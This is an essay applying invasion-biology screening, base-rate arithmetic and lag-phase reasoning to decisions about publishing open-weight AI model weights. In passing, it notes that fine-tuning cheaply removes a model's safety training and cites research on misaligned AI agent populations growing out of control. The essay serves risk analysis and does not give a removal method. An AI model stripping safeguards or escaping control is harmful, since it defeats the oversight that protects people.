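# What invasion biology can teach about releasing open-weight AI models

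## Introducing a species and publishing a model's weights

Invasion biology is the study of species that people carry, on purpose or by accident, into regions where they did not live before. Most of these species have little effect. A few spread over whole countries and do lasting damage, and removing them gets harder and more expensive the further they spread. Governments have responded by checking plants before import, searching for new arrivals, and monitoring species that have stayed rare for a long time.

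Publishing the weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, like importing a species, is very hard to undo. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A company that has trained a large model can keep it on its own computers and sell access to it, or it can publish the weights, which lets anyone download, run and change the model. A model published this way is called an open-weight model. The question is whether the practices that biologists developed for species offer any lessons for people who make decisions about publishing weights.

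### How a species becomes invasive

Botanists used to describe an invasion as a series of barriers, and zoologists as a series of stages. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) merged the two schemes into one that applies to any organism people move. The combined scheme has four stages. In transport, people move individuals out of their native range. In introduction, those individuals arrive, through human action, in a region where the species did not live before. In establishment, the species survives and breeds there over many generations. A species that sustains its population this way without human help is called naturalised. In spread, the population moves away from where it started and meets conditions increasingly different from those it first coped with.

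To become invasive, a species must pass a series of barriers: geography, then the fence or greenhouse that keeps it in captivity or cultivation, then the difficulties of surviving, reproducing, dispersing and coping with new environments. Failure at any one of them stops the invasion, and most species never get past them all. Blackburn and colleagues illustrate this with the wattles, a group of 1,012 mostly Australian acacias, many of which people have taken to South Africa. Black wattle now grows wild over large parts of that country. Growers have also brought in the Bacchus Marsh wattle, but nobody has recorded it outside cultivation. The curry wattle, as far as anyone knows, has never left Australia.

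A species can also move backward through the stages. Budgerigars bred freely on the island of Tresco, off south-west England, between 1972 and 1975, apparently only because people gave them food and shelter. In Florida they spread quite widely and then declined, and nobody knows why. A later introduction of the same species can also succeed where an earlier one died out, as happened with starlings in New York.

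Part of the explanation is propagule pressure, or how many individuals people introduce, how often, and in how many places. A small founding group can die out in a bad season or fail to find mates. Larger and repeated introductions make that less likely and add genetic variety, which helps a population cope with a new climate.

The word "invasive" has two meanings. Blackburn and colleagues call a species invasive if it spreads widely, whatever its effects. They left harm out of their scheme because it does not closely match the stages of invasion. A single fox that reached an Australian island did damage without founding a population, while some widespread species look benign, though they add that this is often because nobody has found evidence of harm. Most policy definitions also require impact. *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard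 and colleagues, 2023), written for the intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES, counts a species as invasive only if there is evidence that it does harm.

Under that stricter definition, harmful species are a minority. Roy and colleagues report more than 37,000 species established outside their native range, with evidence of negative impacts for more than 3,500. The share with such evidence ranges from 6 percent of plants to 22 percent of invertebrates. These percentages probably miss some harm that nobody has studied. But they also exclude introduced species that died out, so the harmful share of all introduced species must be lower than that of established ones.

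### What publishing weights involves

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, reserves the term "open-weight" for models whose parameters anyone can download, modify and retrain. It avoids "open source" because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and some of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This makes little difference to the risk, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model.

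OpenAI's gpt-oss models show how much control a developer gives up by publishing weights. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b for direct download on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the United States government could run them on classified networks cut off from the outside world, with no relationship to OpenAI and no usage policy to negotiate. Anyone else with suitable hardware could also run them without dealing with OpenAI.

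Many users modify the model by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data), merging it with another model, or compressing it to fit a smaller machine. The result is called a derivative, and they can upload it for others to download. Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards the developer trained into a model, and Özcan and colleagues report that this takes little money or effort. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident while training a model for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often fail to detect this. Licences offer only limited protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

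Open-weight models can become very common. Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (September 2026) cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access many different models. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight. These models might be "invasive" under the first definition, which counts only spread. They would not be under the second, because heavy use is not evidence of harm, and most of that use is presumably what the models were published for.

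*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a range of ways to release a model. At one end, customers use the model through an interface without receiving its weights. Next comes gated release, where the developer gives the weights to approved parties under contract. At the other end, the weights are open to everyone. A developer can move along this range only toward greater openness. It can start with a controlled service, see what people do with the model, and publish the weights a year later, which is called staged release. Özcan and colleagues say that open-weight models have "no undo button". After publishing the weights, the developer can delete its own download page, but the copies on other people's disks will keep working.

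The asymmetry also applies to repairs. As Hall notes, a company that runs a closed model can change its safeguards when a new risk appears. The publisher of an open model can release an improved version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Waiting also has a downside, since researchers and businesses go without the model in the meantime, but the developer can still publish it later.

A published model remains available even if people stop using it, so its release cannot be undone. People may well abandon a model when a better one arrives, much as the Florida budgerigars dwindled after their early success. But while a population that has died out can return only if it is introduced again, anyone with a surviving copy of an abandoned model can run it.

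### Three practices and the claims behind them

Biologists and border officials rely on three practices that might carry over to open-weight models. The first is screening before import. Officials score a proposed plant using a questionnaire called a weed risk assessment, then accept it, reject it or ask for further study. The second is early detection and rapid response, which means running organised searches for new introductions and quickly removing or containing them. The third is allowing for lag phases, the periods after introduction when a species stays scarce before it spreads quickly.

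Garlic mustard in South Korea shows why anyone would make such an allowance. Botanists first found the plant, a notorious invader of North American woodland, on Korea's east coast in 2012. It has since appeared at a few sites on the other side of the country, most recently in 2022. In *Unveiling a potential threat to forest ecosystems*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2024) think the Korean populations may be in a lag phase, but they want more evidence. While any plant is scarce, a population that will stay small looks much like one that has yet to spread rapidly, so the botanists worry mainly because of what garlic mustard did elsewhere.

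Carried over to AI, the three practices amount to three claims:

1. A screen before release can pick out the harmful few.
2. A quiet period after release is weak evidence of safety.
3. Early response can still limit harm.

These claims need separate tests, because any one of them could be true while the others are false. The first depends on how well a screen separates harmful candidates from harmless ones, and on the base rate, the share of all candidates that would turn out harmful. When that share is small, even a good screen can reject many harmless candidates for each harmful one it stops. We can check this against the long record of weed risk assessment, but the record for AI models is much shorter.

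Özcan and colleagues already hold something close to the second claim. They wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but that people should not mistake this for evidence of safety, because models were quickly becoming more capable. Rapid progress is a good reason to distrust forecasts about the next model, but it has little bearing on whether a model already published will cause trouble later, which is what a lag phase would mean. Their warning is also too strong if taken literally. If misuse of a dangerous model normally came to light within a month, a quiet year would be quite reassuring, but if it normally took ten years, the same year would be almost no evidence of safety. The second claim therefore depends on how long harm takes to appear, and we can look for evidence of that in the records of both species and models.

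The third claim has a clear basis in biology. IPBES defines an "invasion curve" on which eradication, the removal from a defined area of every individual able to reproduce, becomes less likely and more expensive as a species spreads. Early action works because the invader at first occupies only a few places, and people can still find them. It is much less clear whether published weights ever go through such a period. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes open-weight models as increasingly easy to run, adapt and pass on outside the usual means of tracking. If the second claim holds and the third fails, a developer will learn of the harm late and be able to do little about it, so preventing harm will depend almost entirely on what the developer finds out before publication.

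### Earlier comparisons and a test for new ones

Little has been published on this comparison, and most of it is informal. The closest example is DiscoPosse's February 2026 blog post, *Beware of the AI Cane Toads*. Australian sugar growers imported the cane toad in the 1930s to eat the beetles in their crops. The toads mostly ignored the beetles, multiplied, and poisoned the native animals that tried to eat them. For most of the post, the toads represent guardrails, the filters and refusal training that companies add to make models safe. DiscoPosse argues that these guardrails lead to overconfidence. Open-weight models appear only in the third argument, that heavy restrictions will drive people towards freer models, which will then spread as users fine-tune and merge them. This is a plausible guess, but the post has no data to support it.

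Stone and Stone's law-journal article *Python Hunting* (2025) goes into much more detail on a different problem. It compares the Burmese pythons of the Florida Everglades with robots that their owners have abandoned, and proposes licences for inventors and manufacturers, identity tags for individual machines and bounties for capturing strays. These measures all presuppose a physical object that someone can find and seize. The article also cites two earlier essays, from December 2024 and April 2025, whose titles call AI an invasive species.

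Researchers have also begun to apply ecology to related questions about AI. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives risk indicators from ecological models, and *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses population theory to study when groups of misaligned AI agents would grow out of control. No scholarly work seems to have compared the record of species introductions with the decision to publish a model's weights. Every conclusion about models drawn from plants is therefore an inference, and it needs some check beyond how apt the analogy sounds.

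According to an Undark essay (2025) on the analogy between invasive species and human migrants, comparisons lose their value as scientific models when they stretch too far or focus on irrelevant similarities. Asking why a practice works for species helps guard against this, because a lesson transfers to AI models only if the mechanism behind it also exists for them.

Propagule pressure, the number of organisms that arrive, is a poor analogy for the release of model weights. Limiting arrivals helps against a plant because small populations can die out by chance or for lack of mates or genetic variety. A file faces none of these risks, and a single upload can supply any number of exact copies. Limiting how many copies a developer first hands out would therefore achieve nothing if even one recipient were free to repost the weights. The barrier of captivity is a better analogy. A fence or greenhouse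 holds a species back only while somebody maintains it, and the same is true of the servers and access controls around a closed model. In both cases, the keeper can change the terms while the barrier stands but loses most of that power once it is gone.

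## Tests of weed screening on past introductions

Since the 1990s, biologists have been testing whether a questionnaire can identify harmful plants before anyone imports them. Plants suit this screening because people mostly bring them in on purpose. *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways* (Lonsdale, 2010) cites a count in which 67 percent of the plant species naturalised in Australia had arrived for ornament or farming. A government can require people who import plants deliberately to get permission first. Insects and plant diseases tend to arrive unnoticed with other goods, so nobody requests permission to import them. Publishing a model's weights is also deliberate, so plants are a more useful comparison than insects or diseases.

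### The Australian questionnaire

Paul Pheloung devised the best-known weed risk assessment while working for the Western Australian Department of Agriculture, and Australia began using it at the border in 1997. Australia had recently reviewed its quarantine system and, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Weed risk assessments frequently asked questions*, replaced a list of prohibited plants with a list of permitted ones, so a new species stays out until somebody has assessed it.

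The assessor answers up to 49 questions in eight groups. The Department of Agriculture's *Interpreting the questions in the Weed Risk Assessment system* gives the official wording, most of which is plain enough for a gardener to follow.

| Group | Number of questions | Example, in simplified wording |
|---|---|---|
| Domestication | 3 | Have people cultivated and selected the plant for at least 20 generations? |
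| Climate and distribution | 5 | Does it suit any Australian climate? |
| Weed elsewhere | 5 | Is it a documented weed of farms abroad? |
| Undesirable traits | 12 | Does it climb over and smother other plants? |
| Plant type | 4 | Does it grow in water? |
| Reproduction | 7 | How many years does it need to produce seed? |
| Dispersal | 8 | Do birds spread its seeds? |
| Persistence | 5 | Does it tolerate cutting, cultivation or fire? |

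FAO's *Workshop exercises and discussion*, teaching material from a 2003 meeting on invasive species, explains the scoring. A yes usually scores one point, a no scores zero or minus one, and a blank scores zero. Some answers count for more, so a water plant gets five points because it can choke a river or lake.

The assessor first rates how well the plant suits Australian climates and how good the climate data are. These two ratings determine how much each yes answer about weediness elsewhere counts. The closer the climate match, the more likely the plant is to behave in Australia as it did abroad. Poor climate data raise the score, so uncertainty counts against the plant. A weed of farms or natural ecosystems also scores higher than a weed of gardens and roadsides. According to the official guidance, "a potential weed must have opportunities to show its potential," so if the plant has never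 naturalised abroad, the assessor checks whether people have repeatedly introduced it there. A plant that has failed to naturalise many times is a lower risk than one that nobody has tried.

The assessor then adds up the points, accepting plants that score below 1 and rejecting those that score above 6. A score from 1 to 6 means "evaluate further", which in practice keeps the plant out at least until the importer supplies the missing information. The thresholds came from scoring more than 370 species, ranging from severe weeds to benign and useful plants. The assessor needs only ten answers to produce a score: two on history and distribution, two on undesirable traits and six on biology. Beyond that minimum, an unanswered question usually counts as zero, so a little-known plant can pass partly because nobody has studied it.

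Kudzu, an Asian vine, is convenient to score because its history is well known. UF/IFAS's *Pueraria montana var. lobata*, a University of Florida plant profile, estimates that kudzu covers 2 million acres of forest land in the southern United States. An assessor would therefore answer yes to "naturalised beyond native range" and almost certainly to "environmental weed", and both answers earn weighted points. The Florida Natural Areas Inventory's *Pueraria montana var. lobata* describes a climbing, semi-woody perennial up to 30 metres long, so kudzu also earns a point for a climbing or smothering habit. Because it is a legume, it would probably get the point for nitrogen-fixing woody plants too, although an assessor could question whether a semi-woody plant counts as woody.

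Assessors who worked through the whole sheet reached very different totals for kudzu. PIER's *Pueraria montana var. lobata*, a profile from the Pacific Island Ecosystems at Risk project, lists a score of 9 for Australia and 24 for the Pacific. Both are above 6, so kudzu fails both times. The gap could come from differences in climate, available evidence or how strictly each assessor read the questions. For a less notorious plant, a 15-point gap could easily change the decision.

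Both assessments also had the benefit of hindsight. Kudzu came to the United States in 1876, at the Philadelphia Centennial Exposition, as a forage crop and ornamental. From the mid-1930s its promoters urged southern farmers to plant it to control erosion, and the US Department of Agriculture did not take it off the list of permissible cover plants until 1953. An official with the same questionnaire in 1876 could have seen that kudzu climbs, but could not have given it points for overrunning American forests, because that had not happened yet.

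### Results on known weeds and harmless plants

In a retrospective test, researchers score plants that arrived long ago as if they were new, then compare the scores with what happened. Gordon (2008), in *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment*, averaged the results of tests on islands and continents in temperate and tropical regions. Assessors using the questionnaire correctly rejected 90 percent of major invaders and correctly accepted 70 percent of non-invaders. The other non-invaders were either wrongly rejected (false positives) or left undecided. About 27 percent of all species were left undecided, and a second screen of those species cut the figure to 10 percent.

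Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues (2008) tested the questionnaire in Florida on 158 plant species from 52 families, which they divided into major invaders, minor invaders and non-invaders (*Predicting Invasive Plants in Florida Using the Australian Weed Risk Assessment*). With the second screen, the questionnaire met all the accuracy levels they had hypothesised. In Hawaii, according to Plant Pono's *Risk assessment*, assessors scored 200 plants, while 25 professionals used their own knowledge to rate the same plants as major pests, minor pests or not pests.

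A trial on recent imports led to far fewer rejections. Gordon's team scored 100 species that had entered the United States since 1995, using only evidence from outside the continental United States. They would have accepted more than 70, left 20 undecided and rejected fewer than 10. They had expected to reject a share closer to that in Australia, where officials rejected just under 30 percent of new species. The trial cannot measure accuracy, because too little time has passed to see which plants will become invasive. It is still a better guide to what importers would lose, since an ordinary batch of new plants contains few notorious weeds.

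Weber, Panetta and colleagues (2009), in *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation*, examined Australia's own border decisions to find which answers were most closely tied to the verdict. Grasses and members of the goosefoot family were the most likely to fail, and palms were among the most likely to pass. The researchers then fitted a classification tree, a statistical model that sorts cases using a sequence of questions. With five questions, the tree gave the same verdict as the full questionnaire for 71 percent of species. The questions were whether people spread the plant by accident, whether a plant in the same genus is a weed, whether the plant itself is a weed elsewhere, whether it tolerates cutting, cultivation or fire, and whether it can multiply without seed.

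The 71 percent measures agreement with the questionnaire, not how often the verdicts were right. Accuracy is hard to check from border records, because they don't show whether a rejected plant would have been harmless, and harm from an admitted plant may take decades to appear.

### Dependence on a record elsewhere

Many of the weeds in these tests were already known to be invasive somewhere, so assessors may have done little more than look up their records. Pines allow a harder test because they are all closely related. Researchers scored 115 pine species for New Zealand and for Great Britain. They recorded which species people had introduced, which of those had naturalised, and how far the naturalised ones had spread. Then they scored the species again without using any information about how each had behaved elsewhere.

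When all the answers were included, the scores separated introduced pines from the rest, and naturalised pines from those that had failed to naturalise. They did not predict how far a pine would spread in either country. The naturalisation result depended on the record from elsewhere, and without it the questionnaire may be unable to tell close relatives apart. The introduction result is odd for a weed screen, because it means that people had tended to import the pines most likely to naturalise, many of which foresters then planted.

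Weber and colleagues were more optimistic. The first question in their decision tree was not whether a plant is a weed elsewhere, and they took this as a sign that the questionnaire can catch plants with no history as weeds. When they removed the variables that involve people, a tree with four questions about climate and biology still matched the full questionnaire's verdict for 65 percent of species. Matching the questionnaire is easier than predicting an invasion, though, and with only three possible verdicts some agreement would arise by chance. The two findings are also compatible, because the traits on the questionnaire may be enough to separate plants as different as palms and grasses but too coarse to separate close relatives such as pines.

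Official screens vary in how much of this history they cover. In *A global census of weed risk assessment standards*, Pfadenhauer, Kesler and colleagues (2025) found 20 national screens, used by a total of 81 countries. All of them assess how likely a plant is to spread. Few cover how it has already spread, though several cover the harm it has already done.

Relying on history also has a drawback. Sun, Everts and colleagues argue in *Dark invasions as cryptic components of biological invasions* that risk assessments generally concentrate on species already invasive somewhere, so others go unnoticed. Demonstrating an impact takes long-term data, experiments or before-and-after comparisons, which are all hard to get, so a species with no recorded impact may simply not have been studied.

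### Lonsdale's objections and the replies

Lonsdale thought the reported accuracy was implausibly high. Researchers had obtained those results with questionnaires that deal mainly with the plant, although whether a plant becomes invasive also depends on the place and on chance. One prominent ecologist had called attempts at prediction futile. Lonsdale drew on medicine's long experience of judging screening tests to list several ways in which the weed tests could overstate the questionnaire's accuracy.

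The choice of plants is probably the most serious problem. Researchers typically built a screen on one set of species and then tested it on part of the same set, which often contained an unnaturally large share of terrible weeds and obviously harmless plants, both of which are easy to sort. *Australia's Botanic Gardens weed risk assessment procedure* (2008) reports that a different screen, for botanic gardens, was about 80 percent accurate for plants of high and low risk but less accurate for those in between. Its designers also seem to have chosen the cut-off scores using the same 100 plants on which they reported that accuracy.

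Weed screens did even worse when all the plants being compared had been valued as useful. Smith (2015), in *Predicting biofuel invasiveness*, examined whether the screens can tell invaders from non-invaders among valuable new crops. Biofuels Digest's *Virginia Tech looks at invasive species risk assessment* summarises the results. The researchers put 16 energy crops, 14 farm crops and 10 known weeds, all ten originally introduced for use in farming, through two widely used screens. Neither screen reliably separated weeds from crops, and cereal rye scored as riskier than kudzu. Breeders and farmers want plants that grow fast and survive rough treatment, but lists of weedy traits include these same qualities.

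Lonsdale proposed a stricter test. Researchers would take a large group of incoming plants, find out which became weeds, and draw a random sample of weeds and non-weeds. Other people would then score the sample with a screen built on entirely different species.

Onderdonk, Gordon and colleagues (2010), who defend the questionnaire, conceded in *Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system* that the tests had differed in their share of weeds and in how much evidence assessors required before answering a question. When they used the Florida data to check how much such differences mattered, overall accuracy changed little. Scientists had calibrated the questionnaire in Australia and New Zealand, so its good result in distant Florida suggests that they had not merely fitted it to local plants. These findings do not establish how many rejected plants would have become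 weeds, because that also depends on the base rate.

Lonsdale also worried that assessors often know the answer before they start. Someone scoring a famous weed may resolve every doubtful question against it. Medical researchers avoid this by hiding the diagnosis from the person who runs the test. The Hawaiian test had a partial safeguard, since the professionals gave their ratings without using the questionnaire. Fully hiding a plant's status from assessors seems hard, because several of the questions are directly about whether it is a weed. Lantana had the highest score in Hawaii, 32, and most weed scientists would already know it as a weed.

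Some researchers may have dropped species for which they could not find enough information. Their tests would then cover only well-studied plants, whereas border officials also have to assess obscure ones. The Department of Agriculture points out that assessors can leave questions blank and still reach a verdict, and says this improves prediction for rare and newly discovered species. Allowing blanks lets officials assess more species, but a test that excludes poorly known plants cannot show whether the verdicts on them are as accurate as the rest.

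Another objection is that the tests may rely on evidence nobody had before the invasion. A plant in a new country often looks very different from the same plant at home, where pests and diseases hold it back, so researchers shouldn't take its vigour and seed production from the invaded country. Gordon's trial on recent imports avoided the most obvious form of this problem by excluding evidence from the continental United States, but the assessors could still use evidence from invasions in other countries.

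Finally, Lonsdale noted that the tests treat related species as independent cases and count a plant as harmless if it has not become a weed yet. Some species stay scarce for a very long time before they spread, so a few of the plants counted as harmless may be mislabelled. This could make the questionnaire look either better or worse than it is, because the tests count accepting such a plant as correct and rejecting it as a false positive.

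Lonsdale also complained more broadly that most weed risk assessments identify a hazard without working out how much harm it would do or where. *Likelihood and consequences* (2010) partly addresses this by reanalysing the Hawaiian data, giving each plant one score for the likelihood of invasion and another for the consequences. The product of the two scores identified weeds better than the original score did, without losing accuracy on non-weeds. However, major and minor weeds had similar scores for consequences, so the new method was no better at predicting which weeds would do the most damage once they arrived.

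Despite these objections, the questionnaire has some ability to sort plants. The 90 percent figure is probably too high for a plant that nobody has yet grown outside its native range, because many of the objections concern hindsight, which assessors would not have for such a plant.

### What could stand in for a record of harm

A model whose weights nobody has published also has no record of harm from release elsewhere. Australia can learn from Florida because a plant may take decades to get from one to the other, if it ever does. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people in most of the world can download them the same day, so no country can watch what happens elsewhere and then decide. The developer has to rely instead on the record of a different model, or of the same model under different conditions of use. None of the plant tests involved models, so anything they suggest about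 these substitutes is an inference.

Earlier models in the same family are an obvious source of evidence about a new model. The Australian questionnaire includes a similar question, whether any plant in the same genus with similar biology is a weed, and this was one of the five questions in Weber and colleagues' tree. But related species tend to get the same answer to it, and the pine test suggests that the trait questions may then fail to tell them apart. The Department of Agriculture refuses to assess whole genera because species within a genus vary in how weedy they are.

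Developers usually want a successor to do more than the earlier model, so a bad record carries over better than a good one. If people used an earlier model for fraud, they could probably use a more capable successor too, unless the developer had found a way to train the ability out. If nobody used the earlier model to design a weapon, it may not have been good enough, and the successor might be. A model family's record is likely to be most useful for predicting things that change slowly, such as how quickly users strip out safeguards. What people did with the gpt-oss models could help OpenAI predict how they would modify a successor, but it would be a poorer guide to what the successor would enable them to do.

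Closed models of similar ability give the developer a closer comparison on ability than on conditions of use. The company running a closed model can see at least some attempted misuse, filter requests and ban customers. These controls are a little like the pests and diseases that hold a plant back in its native habitat. The questionnaire asks whether a plant reproduces poorly there, because it may do much better without them. Similarly, a closed model's clean record may owe more to the controls than to the model, and anyone planning serious harm has a reason to avoid a service that can log their requests.

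Harm that occurs despite a closed service's controls is more informative. Users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so those who caused harm through a closed service could presumably do most of the same things with a similar model's weights, and nobody could cut off their access.

Staged release provides a record of the same model under different conditions. Assessors using the questionnaire give a plant's behaviour abroad more weight when the climates match. This approach seems worth borrowing, and a developer could give a trial period more weight when its conditions resemble open release. A year without incidents would be weak evidence if only a few vetted customers had used the model behind strict filters. It would be stronger evidence with many users, varied purposes and light filtering, just as a plant's failure to naturalise is more reassuring after repeated introductions.

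Open-weight models from other developers have already been exposed to the relevant conditions. Their record is useful for judging a new model that is no more capable than those already in circulation. The developer of the most capable open-weight model so far has no record from equally capable models to consult, although a warning would be most useful for that release.

When a question about a model has no answer, the developer has to decide how to score it. The Australian sheet usually gives a missing answer zero, which does little harm when dozens of other answers are available and officials keep doubtful plants out. A developer who copied the scoring without also holding back doubtful models would come close to treating an untried model as one that people had tried and found safe.

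## The arithmetic of screening for rare harm

Even if a questionnaire catches nine in ten weeds, most of the plants it rejects can be harmless when weeds are rare among the plants people ask to import. Some biologists therefore doubt that screening is worthwhile, but others have added up the costs and found that it pays well. The same arithmetic applies to AI models, although some of the necessary numbers are missing.

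### The base-rate effect

Suppose importers propose 1,000 new plants, of which 10 would become invaders, a base rate of 1 percent. Assume, in line with the averages from the retrospective tests, that assessors reject 90 percent of invaders and 30 percent of harmless plants. The 30 percent includes plants left undecided. The assessors reject 9 of the 10 invaders, but they also reject 297 of the 990 harmless plants. Only 9 of the 306 rejected plants, about 3 percent, are invaders.

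Now suppose the assessors use the same questionnaire, but 100 of the 1,000 plants would become invaders, a base rate of 10 percent. They reject 90 invaders and 270 harmless plants, so 25 percent of the rejected plants are invaders.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general result. Call the base rate p, the share of invaders that assessors reject s, and the share of harmless plants they reject f. The share of rejected plants that are invaders is then

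sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

which for the first example is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.297), or 0.029.

Lonsdale thinks this base-rate effect could explain much of the disagreement between ecologists who call prediction futile and those who report accurate screens, because both can be right. When half the plants in a test are weeds, the questionnaire looks very good, since 75 percent of the plants it rejects are weeds. That share is far lower in an ordinary batch of imports, where weeds are rare.

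Reducing false positives helps much more than catching the last few invaders. If 1 percent of plants are invaders, a screen that caught all of them would still reject about 30 harmless plants per invader. A screen that missed a tenth of the invaders but rejected only 3 percent of harmless plants would reject about 3 per invader.

### When a doubtful rejection is still worth making

A plant with a 97 percent chance of being harmless may still be a bad import. Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune used decision theory to make this point in *When to ignore advice* (1999). As Lonsdale summarises it, the right choice depends on how much harm a pest would do compared with how much benefit would be lost by keeping out a useful plant.

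Suppose admitting one invader causes a loss L and admitting one harmless plant brings a benefit B. In the first example, rejecting the 306 plants avoids a loss of 9L and gives up a benefit of 297B. Rejection is worthwhile only if 9L is greater than 297B, so one invader must do more than 33 times as much harm as one harmless plant does good. With a base rate of 10 percent, rejection avoids a loss of 90L and gives up a benefit of 270B, so the harm need only be more than 3 times the good. In each case, the break-even ratio of L to B is the number of false positives divided by the number of true positives.

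At a base rate of 1 percent, assessors accept 694 plants, one of which is an invader. If the harm from that invader (L) is more than 693 times the benefit of a harmless plant (B), the country should keep out all 694 as well. The questionnaire is therefore useful only when the ratio of L to B is between 33 and 693. If the ratio is lower, officials would do better to admit every plant, and if it is higher, to admit none.

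| Base rate | Share of rejected plants that are invaders | L/B above which rejection pays | L/B above which a total ban pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 333 | 6,993 |
| 1% | 3% | 33 | 693 |
| 5.4% | 15% | 6 | 123 |
| 10% | 25% | 3 | 63 |

Officials can also move the cut-off score. A stricter cut-off catches more invaders but also rejects more harmless plants. Researchers quoted in the University of Georgia's *Screening horticultural imports* put the best cut-off where the costs of invasion balance the benefits of the trade.

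### Does plant screening pay?

In *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits*, Keller, Lodge and Finnoff (2007) modelled Australia's trade in ornamental plants to find out how accurate a screen must be before the damage it prevents outweighs the trade it blocks. The threshold was about 70 percent, and the Australian questionnaire was nearly 90 percent accurate, according to *Predicting the occurrence and bioeconomic impact of invasive species* (Keller, Lodge and colleagues, 2007).

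The Union of Concerned Scientists, which wanted the United States to start screening plants, published the main figures. Of the 25,360 foreign plant species introduced to Australia, 1,366 (5.4 percent) had become invasive and caused economic harm. The ornamental plant trade was worth $3.9 billion, invasive ornamentals did more than $2 billion of damage a year, and the screen cost about $213,000 a year to run. On these figures, screening paid for itself in just over ten years and saved up to $1.8 billion over 50 years.

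*More aggressive import screening is cost-effective, says study* (O'Donnell, 2006) reports that imported plants made up about $2.5 billion of the trade. That is about $80 of damage for every $100 of imported plants sold. If future imports resemble past ones, a screen that stops 90 percent of the damage and 30 percent of the sales would prevent $72 of damage and lose $30 of sales. This is only a rough check on the result because it ignores timing. The savings come slowly, since screening does nothing about invaders already in the country and new ones may take decades to do damage.

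The researchers deliberately chose assumptions unfavorable to screening. Their damage estimate was largely herbicide spending and left out lost recreation and the hours people spend pulling weeds. Lodge told Gilroy in *New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs* that they had also used high estimates of the plants' value to the trade.

*Risk Analysis and Bioeconomics of Invasive Species to Inform Policy and Management* (Lodge, Simonin and colleagues, 2016) attributes the result to two conditions. First, an invader does far more damage than a typical traded plant does good. Second, an extra species adds little to the value of the trade, because a lack of choice does not limit people's spending. A gardener who cannot buy one shrub will usually buy another, so the $30 in lost sales overstates the country's loss.

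Hulme reached the opposite conclusion in his review *Weed risk assessment: a way forward or a waste of time?* (2012). He argued that weed screens are usually too inaccurate for such low base rates, even after allowing for costs and benefits. He also doubted that anyone had an objective measure of the harm weeds do, and thought that assessors' biases and the complexity of invasions made prediction unreliable. Even an improved screen, he suggested, might do no better than checking whether a species has invaded elsewhere and whether the climate suits it. He preferred to plan for several possible futures and spend the money on early detection.

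That last criticism supports simpler screens as much as it supports not screening at all. In an unpublished test that Lodge and colleagues describe, Keller applied just those two checks to 154 freshwater fish species introduced to the continental United States. The checks would have flagged 74 percent of the species that went on to have major impacts and 16 percent of those that never established a population. But one of the two checks again requires a record of invasion elsewhere.

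The two sides disagree less about prediction than they seem to. At Keller's base rate of 5.4 percent, about 85 percent of the plants that the questionnaire rejects are harmless, but screening still saves money if invaders are expensive enough. The economic evidence favours screening, though much of it comes from a small group of researchers. *Promise and challenges of risk assessment* (Keller and Kumschick, 2017) cites four analyses that found large gains, and Keller is a named author of at least three. A study of reptile and amphibian imports to the United States also supports screening. It estimated a net benefit of $54,000 to $141,000 per species, assuming moderate damage from the species that establish themselves, according to UC Davis' *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows*.

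### Uncertainty about the base rate

The rate could be lower than Keller's 5.4 percent. According to UC Weed Science's *Development of a More Accurate Weed Risk Assessment Model*, about 1 percent of the thousands of ornamental plants that the nursery industry has introduced have escaped and done economic or ecological damage. If future Australian imports had that rate and each invader did the same damage as before, the damage per $100 of sales would fall from $80 to about $15. Screening would then prevent about $13 of damage at a cost of about $30 in sales, so it would lose money unless the true damage were much higher or most customers bought something else instead.

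The questionnaire's inventor and one of its main critics worked together on this problem in Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung's *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness* (2006), which aimed to turn each plant's score into a probability that it would become a weed. They corrected for the surplus of weeds among the plants used to set up the questionnaire, then resampled the data many times and treated the base rate as a range of possible values. The resulting probabilities were highly sensitive to the base rate, so uncertainty about it made the verdict on each plant uncertain too. Even so, they found the existing cut-offs consistent with a high expected loss from letting in a weed by mistake, which means Australia's officials seem to act as if L is much larger than B.

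The value of a screen can also vary greatly from one set of species to another. Sahlin, Rydén and colleagues (2011), in *A benefit analysis of screening for invasive species*, measured this value by how much a screen improves decisions compared with using the base rate alone. By this measure, a screen that never changes a decision has no value, however accurate it is. For seaweeds introduced to Europe, the benefit ranged from 0.6 percent to 19 percent of the loss from introducing one invader.

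### Marginal risk and marginal benefit

To apply the rule to models, let L be the harm done by publishing a dangerous model's weights and B the benefit of publishing a harmless one's, both measured against what would happen otherwise. The harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow is called marginal risk. If criminals can already get the same help from a cheap closed service or an older open-weight model, a new release adds little. Most evaluations still do not compare models with these alternatives systematically, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

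The same discount applies to benefits. If researchers can already download an equally good model, they lose little when a developer withholds a new one. So for a model that resembles many others, L and B are both small, and wrongly releasing or withholding it does not matter much. The most capable open-weight model so far could add a lot of both harm and benefit.

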